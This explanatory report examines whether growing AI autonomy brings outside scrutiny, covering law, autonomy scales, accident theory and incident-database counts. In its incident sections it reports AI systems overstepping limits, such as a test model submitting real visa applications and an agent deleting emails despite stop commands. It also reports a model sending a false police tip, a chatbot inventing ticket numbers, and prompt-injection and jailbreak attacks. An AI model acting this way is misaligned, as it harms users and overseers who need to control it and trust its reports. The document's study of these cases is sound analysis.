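# Outside scrutiny of AI systems as they make more decisions on their own

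## What autonomy and outside scrutiny mean

AI systems differ in how much they do before a person steps in. One program might read a claim for a disability benefit and recommend refusing it, leaving the decision to an official. Another might make the decision itself. An AI agent might refuse the claim, write to the claimant, update the payment records and file the paperwork with a second department, all without an official's approval.

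Autonomy, the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, grows across these cases. Outside scrutiny is examination of a system by anyone whom neither its developer (the organisation that builds it) nor its user controls, such as a regulator, a court or a newspaper. Testing whether more autonomy brings more scrutiny takes some care with terms, because several of the obvious ones cover quite different things.

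### Automated decisions and AI agents

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a situation that software makes with no meaningful human judgement in the individual case. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "meaningful", a term that UK data protection law also uses. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. Someone subject to a decision that is both has a right to information about it, and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These rules took effect in February 2026. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based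 on safeguards.

Automated decision-making does not require AI. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), notes that quite unsophisticated software can fall under the rules. A decision can also count as automated when a human is involved. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector innovation body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review must be more than a token gesture. The legal publisher Chambers tells employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. An official who signs every recommended refusal without opening the file would probably fail this test, and the program making the recommendations would then be making automated decisions. Nobody could discover this by looking at the software alone. In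 a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or accounts. Definitions vary considerably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selected 30 prominent products. Among other criteria, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction and be able to change things on a computer as well as converse. The second condition matters most for scrutiny because an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot often causes harm only when a person acts on its output.

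### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea work. The most familiar scale now is the one for cars, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard also known as J3016. It sorts driving features into six levels according to what the driver does and what the system does.

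At Level 0 the driver does everything, although the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature controls both, but the driver still watches the road and supervises. Level 3 is a large step because the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person only has to be ready to take over. SAE calls these conditions (road types, weather, speed, area) the operational design domain. At Level 4 the person no longer has to be ready, because the system itself brings the car to a safe state if something fails, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. A Level 5 system does the same but isn't restricted to certain conditions, so it can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

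SAE warns against reading the levels as a ranking of how advanced a car is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology. Manufacturers assign the levels instead of measuring them, since SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify one. A level therefore describes how the person and the system are meant to divide the work. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver sits ready to intervene, and a person who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still formally the one who must take over. Anyone investigating a crash has to establish separately what the person and the system were actually doing.

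*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. It illustrates each level with the same example, a user asking for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out.

- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, or summarises a report when the user asks for it.
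- Level 2, collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Level 3, consultant. The agent leads and checks with the user about direction and sources. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but cannot take the controls.
- Level 4, approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example when a database requires a password.
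- Level 5, observer. The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

SAE avoids the word "autonomous", partly because driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands, so they are not really self-governing. Staufer and colleagues use the word only to mean automation without a person in the loop, and don't imply that the system has independent will. This narrower sense is the useful one for questions about supervision.

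### Autonomy as a choice

Feng and colleagues hold the model, tools, computer and request constant across all five levels and change only the design of the interaction. This is central to their argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

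Other scales tie autonomy to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become available as general capabilities advance. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, since Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and few people would want a Level 5 agent that fails at most of its tasks. But people can still keep the approval step for a capable system or remove it for a poor one.

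Autonomy is harder to measure separately from capability than to define separately. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a task with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it reaches a set pass rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's autonomy level. However, how much help an agent needs depends heavily on its capability, so the test partly measures capability, which it is supposed to exclude.

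Deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, can also choose how autonomous it is. Staufer and colleagues placed products on the Feng scale and found that many span several levels. ChatGPT's interface ranges from answering questions at Level 1 to taking actions on websites at Level 4. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval for actions by default. The deployer can change that setting, and agents that start automatically when a record changes can then run at Level 5. Two companies may therefore run the same product with very different amounts of supervision.

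Users' habits also change the level of autonomy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied millions of interactions with its systems. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent moved towards approving actions automatically, but also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong, so fewer approvals did not simply mean less attention. Feng and colleagues worry about the reverse at Level 4, where disengaged users may rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. Human oversight means any arrangement that lets a person watch, correct or stop a system, and an approval step in a system's design is weak evidence of it.

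### Incidents, near misses, control incidents and misuse

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use led to harm or crossed a limit someone had set for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and altered the system until the machine was unusable. Some definitions require harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the intergovernmental OECD, counts an event only if AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

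A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Ezell and colleagues describe how security testers extracted sensitive user information from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email containing malicious instructions. The test gave warning of a weakness that would have led to an incident if a thief had sent the same email.

A control incident occurs when an AI agent, without being instructed to, compromises the limits its operator set or human oversight of it. The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), US federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that appears to fit. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department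 website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. The department processed none of them, so under a definition that requires harm, this might not count as an incident.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, such as when a fraudster has an agent write phishing emails tailored to each victim. Whether an incident is misuse or a control incident depends on who gave the instruction. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action as instructed if it follows from an attacker's hidden text, so an attack like the one on Copilot would not primarily be a control incident even if a criminal carried it out.

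Hoefer points out that an attack and an unprompted breach can produce similar headlines. Telling them apart usually requires the agent's logs and the user's prompts, and Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases seldom contain these. This makes it hard to link incidents to autonomy. For example, a wave of fraud could raise a count of "AI incidents" even if every system involved stayed under close human direction.

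### Ethical failures and safety failures

Ethical failures wrong people without physically hurting anyone, such as when a system treats one group worse than another, or when its deployer gives no reasons for a decision and offers no appeal. The UK Act addresses these failures with rights to information, to human intervention and to contest a decision. Safety failures involve injury, damage or intrusion, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or an agent breaking into a computer. The OECD's list of harms covers both kinds of failure.

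One system can fail in both ways at once. The ICO gives the example of a hospital that uses an algorithm to sort incoming patients by urgency, based on symptoms, medical history and demographic indicators, with no meaningful human involvement. Suppose the algorithm underrates the urgency of patients from one ethnic group. A patient from that group who waits too long and deteriorates has been injured, and has also been discriminated against by a process that nobody explained. A patient-safety investigator and a data protection regulator could both investigate, and they would look for different things.

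A crash tends to be visible on the day it happens, but an unfair refusal looks like any other until someone compares a large number of refusals.

### Who scrutinises, and with what powers

Outsiders differ most in what they can force an organisation to hand over or change. The details vary by country, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Who | What they can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Documents and answers within its remit; often fines and orders to change a practice | The remit may cover only one aspect of a system |
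| Court | Evidence and testimony; compensation; the reversal of an unlawful decision | Someone has to bring a case |
| Legislature | In many countries, witnesses and papers; new law | Seldom settles what happened in a single case |
| Accident investigator | Wreckage, recordings, data and interviews | Usually recommends changes and cannot punish |
| Independent evaluator | Usually nothing; tests models or investigates incidents with access that the developer grants | The developer sets the terms |
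| Journalist | Nothing from a company; public-records laws reach some public bodies | Relies on leaks, witnesses and documents |
| Researcher | Much the same as a journalist | Relies on public products and voluntary answers |

An index of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues shows the weakness of the last group. They gave the companies behind the agents four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies provided substantive comments. There was no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact.

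Strong powers may also lead companies to write less in incident reports, or to report only what meets the reporting threshold, the legal definition an event must satisfy before a report becomes compulsory. Hoefer observes that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is for preventing the next incident. Other industries have faced the same problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and discusses, among other design questions, whether a regulatory or a non-regulatory agency should run the system and how voluntary channels should fit with compulsory ones.

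### The claim in four steps

The idea that autonomy drives scrutiny is really a chain of four claims:

1. AI systems act with less supervision than before.
2. As a result, their failures change in kind or become more numerous.
3. People outside the organisation learn of those failures.
4. Those people respond with reviews and rules.

Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. The first can be wrong because wider use does not necessarily mean looser supervision. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub software projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, but that figure does not measure how closely people supervise the agents. The second step needs a measure of exposure, meaning how much people use a system, counted in miles, tasks or users. If use and failures both double, the systems are no more dangerous per task.

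The third step can easily fail because the people affected may not know that an AI system was involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Hoefer reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, so the failure went more than two months without an outside response.

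At the fourth step, outsiders can learn of a failure but choose not to act, or lack the power to. They can also respond to something other than autonomy. A decades-old program that refuses benefits by a fixed rule makes automated decisions, as a modern agent might, but a public inquiry into it would be poor evidence that growing autonomy caused the inquiry.

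## Theoretical reasons why delegated decisions call for outside review

An organisation that hands decisions to a machine can review the results itself. The case for having outsiders review them as well rests mainly on four arguments: who can fairly be blamed for what the machine does, who is blamed in practice, who holds the evidence, and how complex systems fail. Political scientists who study disasters have a separate theory about whether outside review actually happens when it is warranted.

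### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. With ordinary machines, the operating manual settles who has control. If a properly used candle burns down the house, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
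3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts by, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or because it replaces an expert who isn't available.
5. Some harmful acts are therefore ones that no person controlled well enough to deserve the blame.

In one example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average performance will approach the best possible, but could not have foreseen or prevented this particular failure.

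Matthias wanted moral practice and the law to address the gap, but did not call for outside investigators. The argument for them adds that if blame cannot discipline the people who build and run a machine, someone else has to find out what went wrong and press for changes. One alternative is to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxation or insurance, both of which Matthias mentions. An insurer could in principle pay the victims without anyone investigating the machine.

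The obvious objection is that people chose to deploy the machine and can be held liable for that choice. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think nobody can close the responsibility gap, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. The deflationists have a good case. Many legal systems hold people liable for some harms they could not have foreseen, and Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Matthias also dismisses knowledge of error rates, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. This seems too quick, because a company that knows its lifts will occasionally strand someone has accepted that risk, even if it cannot predict who or when.

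*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts much of this objection, but argues that liability must be reflected in preventive controls and in evidence for later review, because otherwise it mostly takes effect after the damage is done. The need for these measures is greater for an agent that can change a simulation's settings and submit the run than for one that can only read files. If the paper is right, deployer liability creates a need for outside review, since a court can do little without a record of what happened.

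The deployer may also be hard to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses ways to hold an agent's owner accountable, "if one can be found". Open-source software projects already face a version of this problem. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) found that two of six projects, LLVM and matplotlib, had policies that explicitly covered submissions from autonomous agents. The other four made "the contributor" responsible and left open what happens when there is no human contributor.

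Matthias's argument applies only partly to today's agents, because they generally run on models whose training ended before release, whereas the lift in Matthias's example keeps learning. But Matthias also points out that engineers cannot read a neural network's behaviour from its internal weights and must infer it by testing, which is still a reason to expect surprises from today's agents.

### The moral crumple zone

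Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when nobody is fairly to blame, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators, but formal rules may leave responsibility with the operator. US aviation rules, for example, still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Automation also makes operators worse at the tasks they still have, because skills fade and attention drops when a machine does most of the work. When something goes wrong, early news coverage concentrates on whoever was at the controls. An outside investigator with more time and a wider remit may be better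 placed to examine the roles of designers and managers.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots. A typical CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish sees the same pattern in the 2018 Uber crash, where attention soon turned to the safety driver.

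Operators do make mistakes, however, and blaming only the designers would also be wrong. Elish accepts this and gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer, not the technicians, after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish suggests that timing contributed, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish chose a few well-known cases to explain a concept, so they cannot show how often the wrong party is blamed.

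Outside review does not always correct it, either. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission recommended more attention to how people work with control systems. In the same report, the commission stated that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging.

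### Who holds the evidence

Investigators need records to trace a failure beyond the nearest human. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the temptation to look for a human scapegoat when AI agents fail, but argues that people can still locate a fault if they have kept sufficiently detailed descriptions of how each agent should behave. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes tracing responsibility through execution records and structured logs, with people using their judgement to assign responsibility based on the results.

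The developer or deployer usually holds these records and decides which to keep. It also has reasons not to share them, since they could help a plaintiff or draw a regulator's attention. When it reviews itself and reports no serious problem, outsiders learn little, because it might have reported the same thing even if it had found one.

A developer's clean report on its own system can be weak evidence that the system is safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that an outsider thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that the developer would publish a clean report 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, a clean report raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If an independent reviewer would clear 90% of safe systems but only 20% of unsafe ones, a clean report from that reviewer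 would raise the probability from 50% to about 82%.

Organisations can conceal problems for a long time. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) recounts that the Japanese utility TEPCO took 20 months after the Fukushima nuclear disaster to admit that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. But self-review can also fail when everyone is honest. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies an idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. When an organisation repeatedly breaks a safety norm and nothing bad happens, its staff come to regard the practice as normal, and the people closest to the danger may sincerely report that all is well.

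Insiders, however, usually understand the system best, and they sometimes volunteer bad news. An admission of failure is fairly strong evidence because few companies would invent one. Anthropic itself, for example, told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip. Outsiders can also miss things, so a reviewer needs access and competence as well as independence. *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) describes an inspection that failed. In 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Shortly afterward, the US workplace safety regulator inspected a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia and gave it a clean bill of health. Nine months later, a similar leak there put about 135 people in hospital, and the regulator came back and found numerous violations.

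How to get that access is still disputed. At a 2026 event on failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, with the ability to investigate serious incidents.

### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory of accidents, which began with a paper on Three Mile Island and became a book in 1984, centers on two properties of a system. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to step in. Parts and people in any system occasionally fail. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine and spread despite everyone's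 best efforts, and called the results "normal accidents" for that reason.

At Three Mile Island, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. A relief valve then jammed open, and a backup supply didn't work because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. Operators misread the situation and switched off the remaining pumps. Checking each part separately would not have revealed how these failures could combine. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for a model's accuracy, argues that AI safety is likewise a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations around the model.

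More safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. According to the publisher of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped produce the Chernobyl meltdown. If no check can prevent these accidents, an outside reviewer can't either, which makes it difficult to use Perrow's theory to argue for outside review. His remedies were to divide systems into modules, so that a failure in one does not spread, or to abandon the most dangerous systems.

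Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call Perrow's argument unnecessarily pessimistic. They agree that backup devices can cause accidents, but say that he considered no engineering solution besides them. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control loosens coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. An outside reviewer could ask for similar changes to an AI agent, such as a delay before it makes a payment.

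The theory applies to fewer cases than its popularity suggests. Perrow did not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because their managers had not tried hard to be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying the theory to an AI system requires an account of the actual interactions. It also says that dividing responsibility among several parties can support effective checks if their roles are clear. Autonomy is not one of Perrow's two properties. Removing an approval step probably tightens coupling, but an agent working alone on a spare copy of some data could be highly autonomous and still do little damage.

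### Why scrutiny comes in bursts

All four arguments would support steady review, but in practice attention to a risk often jumps after a disaster. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for events that draw attention in this way. In his theory, policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together. These moments, called "policy windows", soon close.

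Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, made the idea more precise. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, causes harm or reveals possible future harm, and affects a definable area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The word "potential" is important because the theory could never be wrong if researchers called an event "focusing" only after it had drawn attention.

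For AI, the prediction is that vivid single events will draw more review than larger harms that are spread out. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian fits the full definition. Thousands of wrongful benefit refusals over several years may do more damage, but they are not sudden, and the claimants may not know about one another. Leicht adds in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that people may recognise a harm as AI-related only after a delayed investigation, when the political opportunity has passed.

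This is a tendency at best. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, 2021) compared six sets of disease outbreaks between 1995 and 2020. COVID-19 did not meet most of the definition, since it was global and built up over weeks, and officials knew about it before the public did. It still had by far the largest effect on attention in Congress and *The New York Times*. So a diffuse harm can dominate the agenda if it is large enough and the numbers rise fast. A scattered harm can also become a public controversy. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) lists the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in UK visa selection among the incidents that shifted AI policy.

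DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which one-off events tended not to open policy windows, which opened instead after experience had accumulated. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. The amount of scrutiny after a failure therefore depends partly on who organises around it, as well as on how bad it was.

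### The case against scandal-driven rules

Critics of this pattern start with the benefits of automation, which scandals leave out. Automation can reduce error, and Elish acknowledges that it has made flying significantly safer. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its false alarms could cause distress, but the alternative may be no diagnosis. Reviewers who start from a disaster examine the machine's failures and have no particular reason to count the failures it prevented.

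Scrutiny also has drawbacks. US nuclear operators have long argued that too much regulation interferes with safe practices. Perrow answered with a story about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sharply increased inspections after some embarrassing near misses. A senator who had received large donations from the industry threatened to halve the commission's budget, and it cut the inspections back. The story is good evidence that the industry had political power, but it doesn't show whether the extra inspections made the plants safer.

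The more serious worry is that rules written after a scandal will address the wrong risk. Perrow notes that investigators can always find some regulatory failure after an accident, and can declare almost anything to be its cause. If Elish is right, blame is also most likely to be misplaced just after a highly publicised accident, when a policy window is open. In a 2018 workshop paper, Birkland warns against assuming that events speed up policies that address the real problem. New laws are weak evidence of learning, since DeLeo and colleagues find that many only put more money into existing programmes.

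Waiting for calmer times risks getting nothing done. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm concludes that advocates should prepare their proposals before a crisis. This would make hasty drafting less likely, but people with a proposal ready may be tempted to attach it to whatever disaster comes along.

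In Kingdon's theory, problems can also gain attention less dramatically, through indicators, which are statistics that track a problem over time. Indicators could reveal diffuse harms that make no headlines, and could show how often a system failed relative to how often it worked. Kingdon thought policymakers often would not act on indicators until an event prompted them to.

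## What incident counts show

A few public databases of AI incidents are the closest thing AI has to Kingdon's indicators. Their totals have risen quickly. To judge whether the rise means that AI systems do more damage as people supervise them less, readers mainly need to know how each database finds its cases and how much AI use grew over the same period.

### Counts based on news reports

The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for a case to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical review of the field, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022.

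Another tally of the same database gives 346 incidents for 2025. Both figures can be right, because the editors add incidents to past years as they learn of them. Stanford HAI warns that the total therefore depends on the date of the count. These late additions probably don't explain the rise, since the editors have had an extra year to add incidents to 2024, which should make 2025 look low by comparison.

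A harder problem is that the editors' own interests shape what they add. *AI Incident Roundup* covered 148 new entries for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026) and 101 for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). But the newer batch includes a group of cases from Kosovo, which Atherton found by noticing manipulated media around an election there and working backwards through local coverage. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. One entry in the batch is dated 2020, while several incidents involving AI agents in late July 2026 missed the cutoff. Atherton cautions that such clusters do not measure how often harms occurred.

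The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of editors to search the news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its peak month, which is more than the hand-edited AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Stanford HAI considers the hand-edited records higher in quality, but notes that they accumulate slowly and lean towards English-language media and prominent cases.

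In both sources, one entry can represent different amounts of harm. An entry in the AI Incident Database concerns the chat platform Discord, whose automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and another concerns a delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor, although it describes a study of nearly 700 cases. A yearly total is therefore closer to a count of news stories than to a measure of harm.

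The number of news stories about AI has grown, which suggests that a news-based count of incidents could keep rising just because journalists write more about AI. The OECD remarks that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer per use, because AI news also covers topics such as investment and product launches, which have little to do with how often people use the technology.

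A survey of companies does not rely on journalists to report incidents. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions, excluding China, whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said they had, but the share of those reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents may have become more frequent at a fairly constant group of companies, or those companies may have become better at noticing them.

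### How much of the total is misuse

A rising total says little about autonomy unless autonomous systems caused a good part of it. Atherton sorted the 148 entries from May to July 2026 into ten groups:

| Group | New entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% |
| Political influence operations | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and official documents | 19 | 13% |
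| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
| Sexual imagery and abuse | 12 | 8% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | 7% |
| Agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 | 7% |
| Public-sector power and automated decisions | 8 | 5% |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 | 3% |

Almost all the entries in the groups for scams, influence operations and sexual imagery involve people using AI to deceive or abuse others. Together these groups contain 64 entries, or 43% of the total. Without the entries from Kosovo, their share is 37%, still more than four times that of the agentic group.

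Judging by their titles, at least six of the 11 agentic entries describe people who attacked an AI system or used one for an attack. These include a ransomware operation and a user who used a Morse code prompt to trick a trading bot into sending $200,000 in tokens. By contrast, one entry that does look like a control incident involved an agent that reportedly tried to delete its user's emails despite commands to stop.

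A tracker at MIT uses a language model to classify every report in the database. The model's answers agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. About half of all incidents are classified as intentional. The largest risk category is malicious actors, where the vast majority of incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The second largest is failures and limitations of AI systems. The most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos, which a person normally directs.

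These are shares of the whole database, so they don't directly show what caused the increase. Comparing the two batches of new entries gives a rough check. The later batch has 47 more entries than the earlier one. Its 11 agentic cases would account for less than a quarter of that difference even if the earlier batch had none. Adding its 18 entries on physical systems raises this upper limit to 62%, but that would require the earlier batch to have had no incidents with robots or driverless cars either, which is hard to believe. Misuse probably accounts for the largest part of the overall rise, and failures of autonomous agents for a fairly small part.

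A larger share of incidents involves agents under a broader definition. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC for 98 agent products by name and for anything tagged "agentic". Screening left 695 incidents, nearly a fifth of the records, compared with 7% in Atherton's grouping. The share depends heavily on whether a researcher starts from the product involved or from what went wrong.

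An incident can also involve both misuse and autonomy, and counting it only as misuse would hide the role of autonomy. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Anthropic's coding agent to automate 80–90% of the work. This is misuse because the attackers chose the targets and intended the harm, but an agent that needed approval for every step would have been much less useful to them.

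### Counts of agents that disobey

An AI agent that deletes a programmer's files may seriously disrupt that person's work, but it seldom makes the news. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such cases on X, where people post screenshots of what their AI systems have done. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

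"Scheming" here means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer or deployer wants. The paper also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes openly ignoring an instruction, so its cases are a good deal broader than its title. The method had four steps:

1. The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI along with a word suggesting deception or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
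2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and arrived at 698 incidents.

The first month had 65 incidents and the last had 319, a 4.9-fold rise that is far too large to be day-to-day chance.

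Most of the individual cases are modest. About three-quarters (516) scored 5, which means the post gave clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour seemed more likely than an ordinary error, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the source was open to doubt. Only one case scored 8 and none scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse. They also accept that the more serious losses, such as deleted databases, might have happened because an agent misunderstood its instructions. Some cases involve little autonomy. In one, the chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

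To test the scoring, the researchers compared the model's scores for 52 posts with those of two human experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two experts' agreement was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is a respectable result, but the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour. Only 895 of the 183,420 real posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, roughly half of the 895 would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts would be very unlikely to reveal an error that rare.

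Such errors would cast more doubt on the total of 698 than on the rise. If a model misjudged a constant fraction of posts, false cases would increase only as fast as the number of posts, which grew 1.7-fold.

The paper makes a similar comparison to check whether people were simply talking more about AI misbehaving. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose from 31,159 in the first month to 53,449 in the last. The number of posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Credible cases rose much faster than either, so more talk about AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

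The comparison cannot rule out that many more people were using agents. Several new models and agent products came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025. People may also have become more likely to post good evidence, for instance because screenshots of misbehaving agents had become popular. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention wider use and changes in reporting as possible causes, and say that their method can't reliably track whether models are becoming more inclined to scheme.

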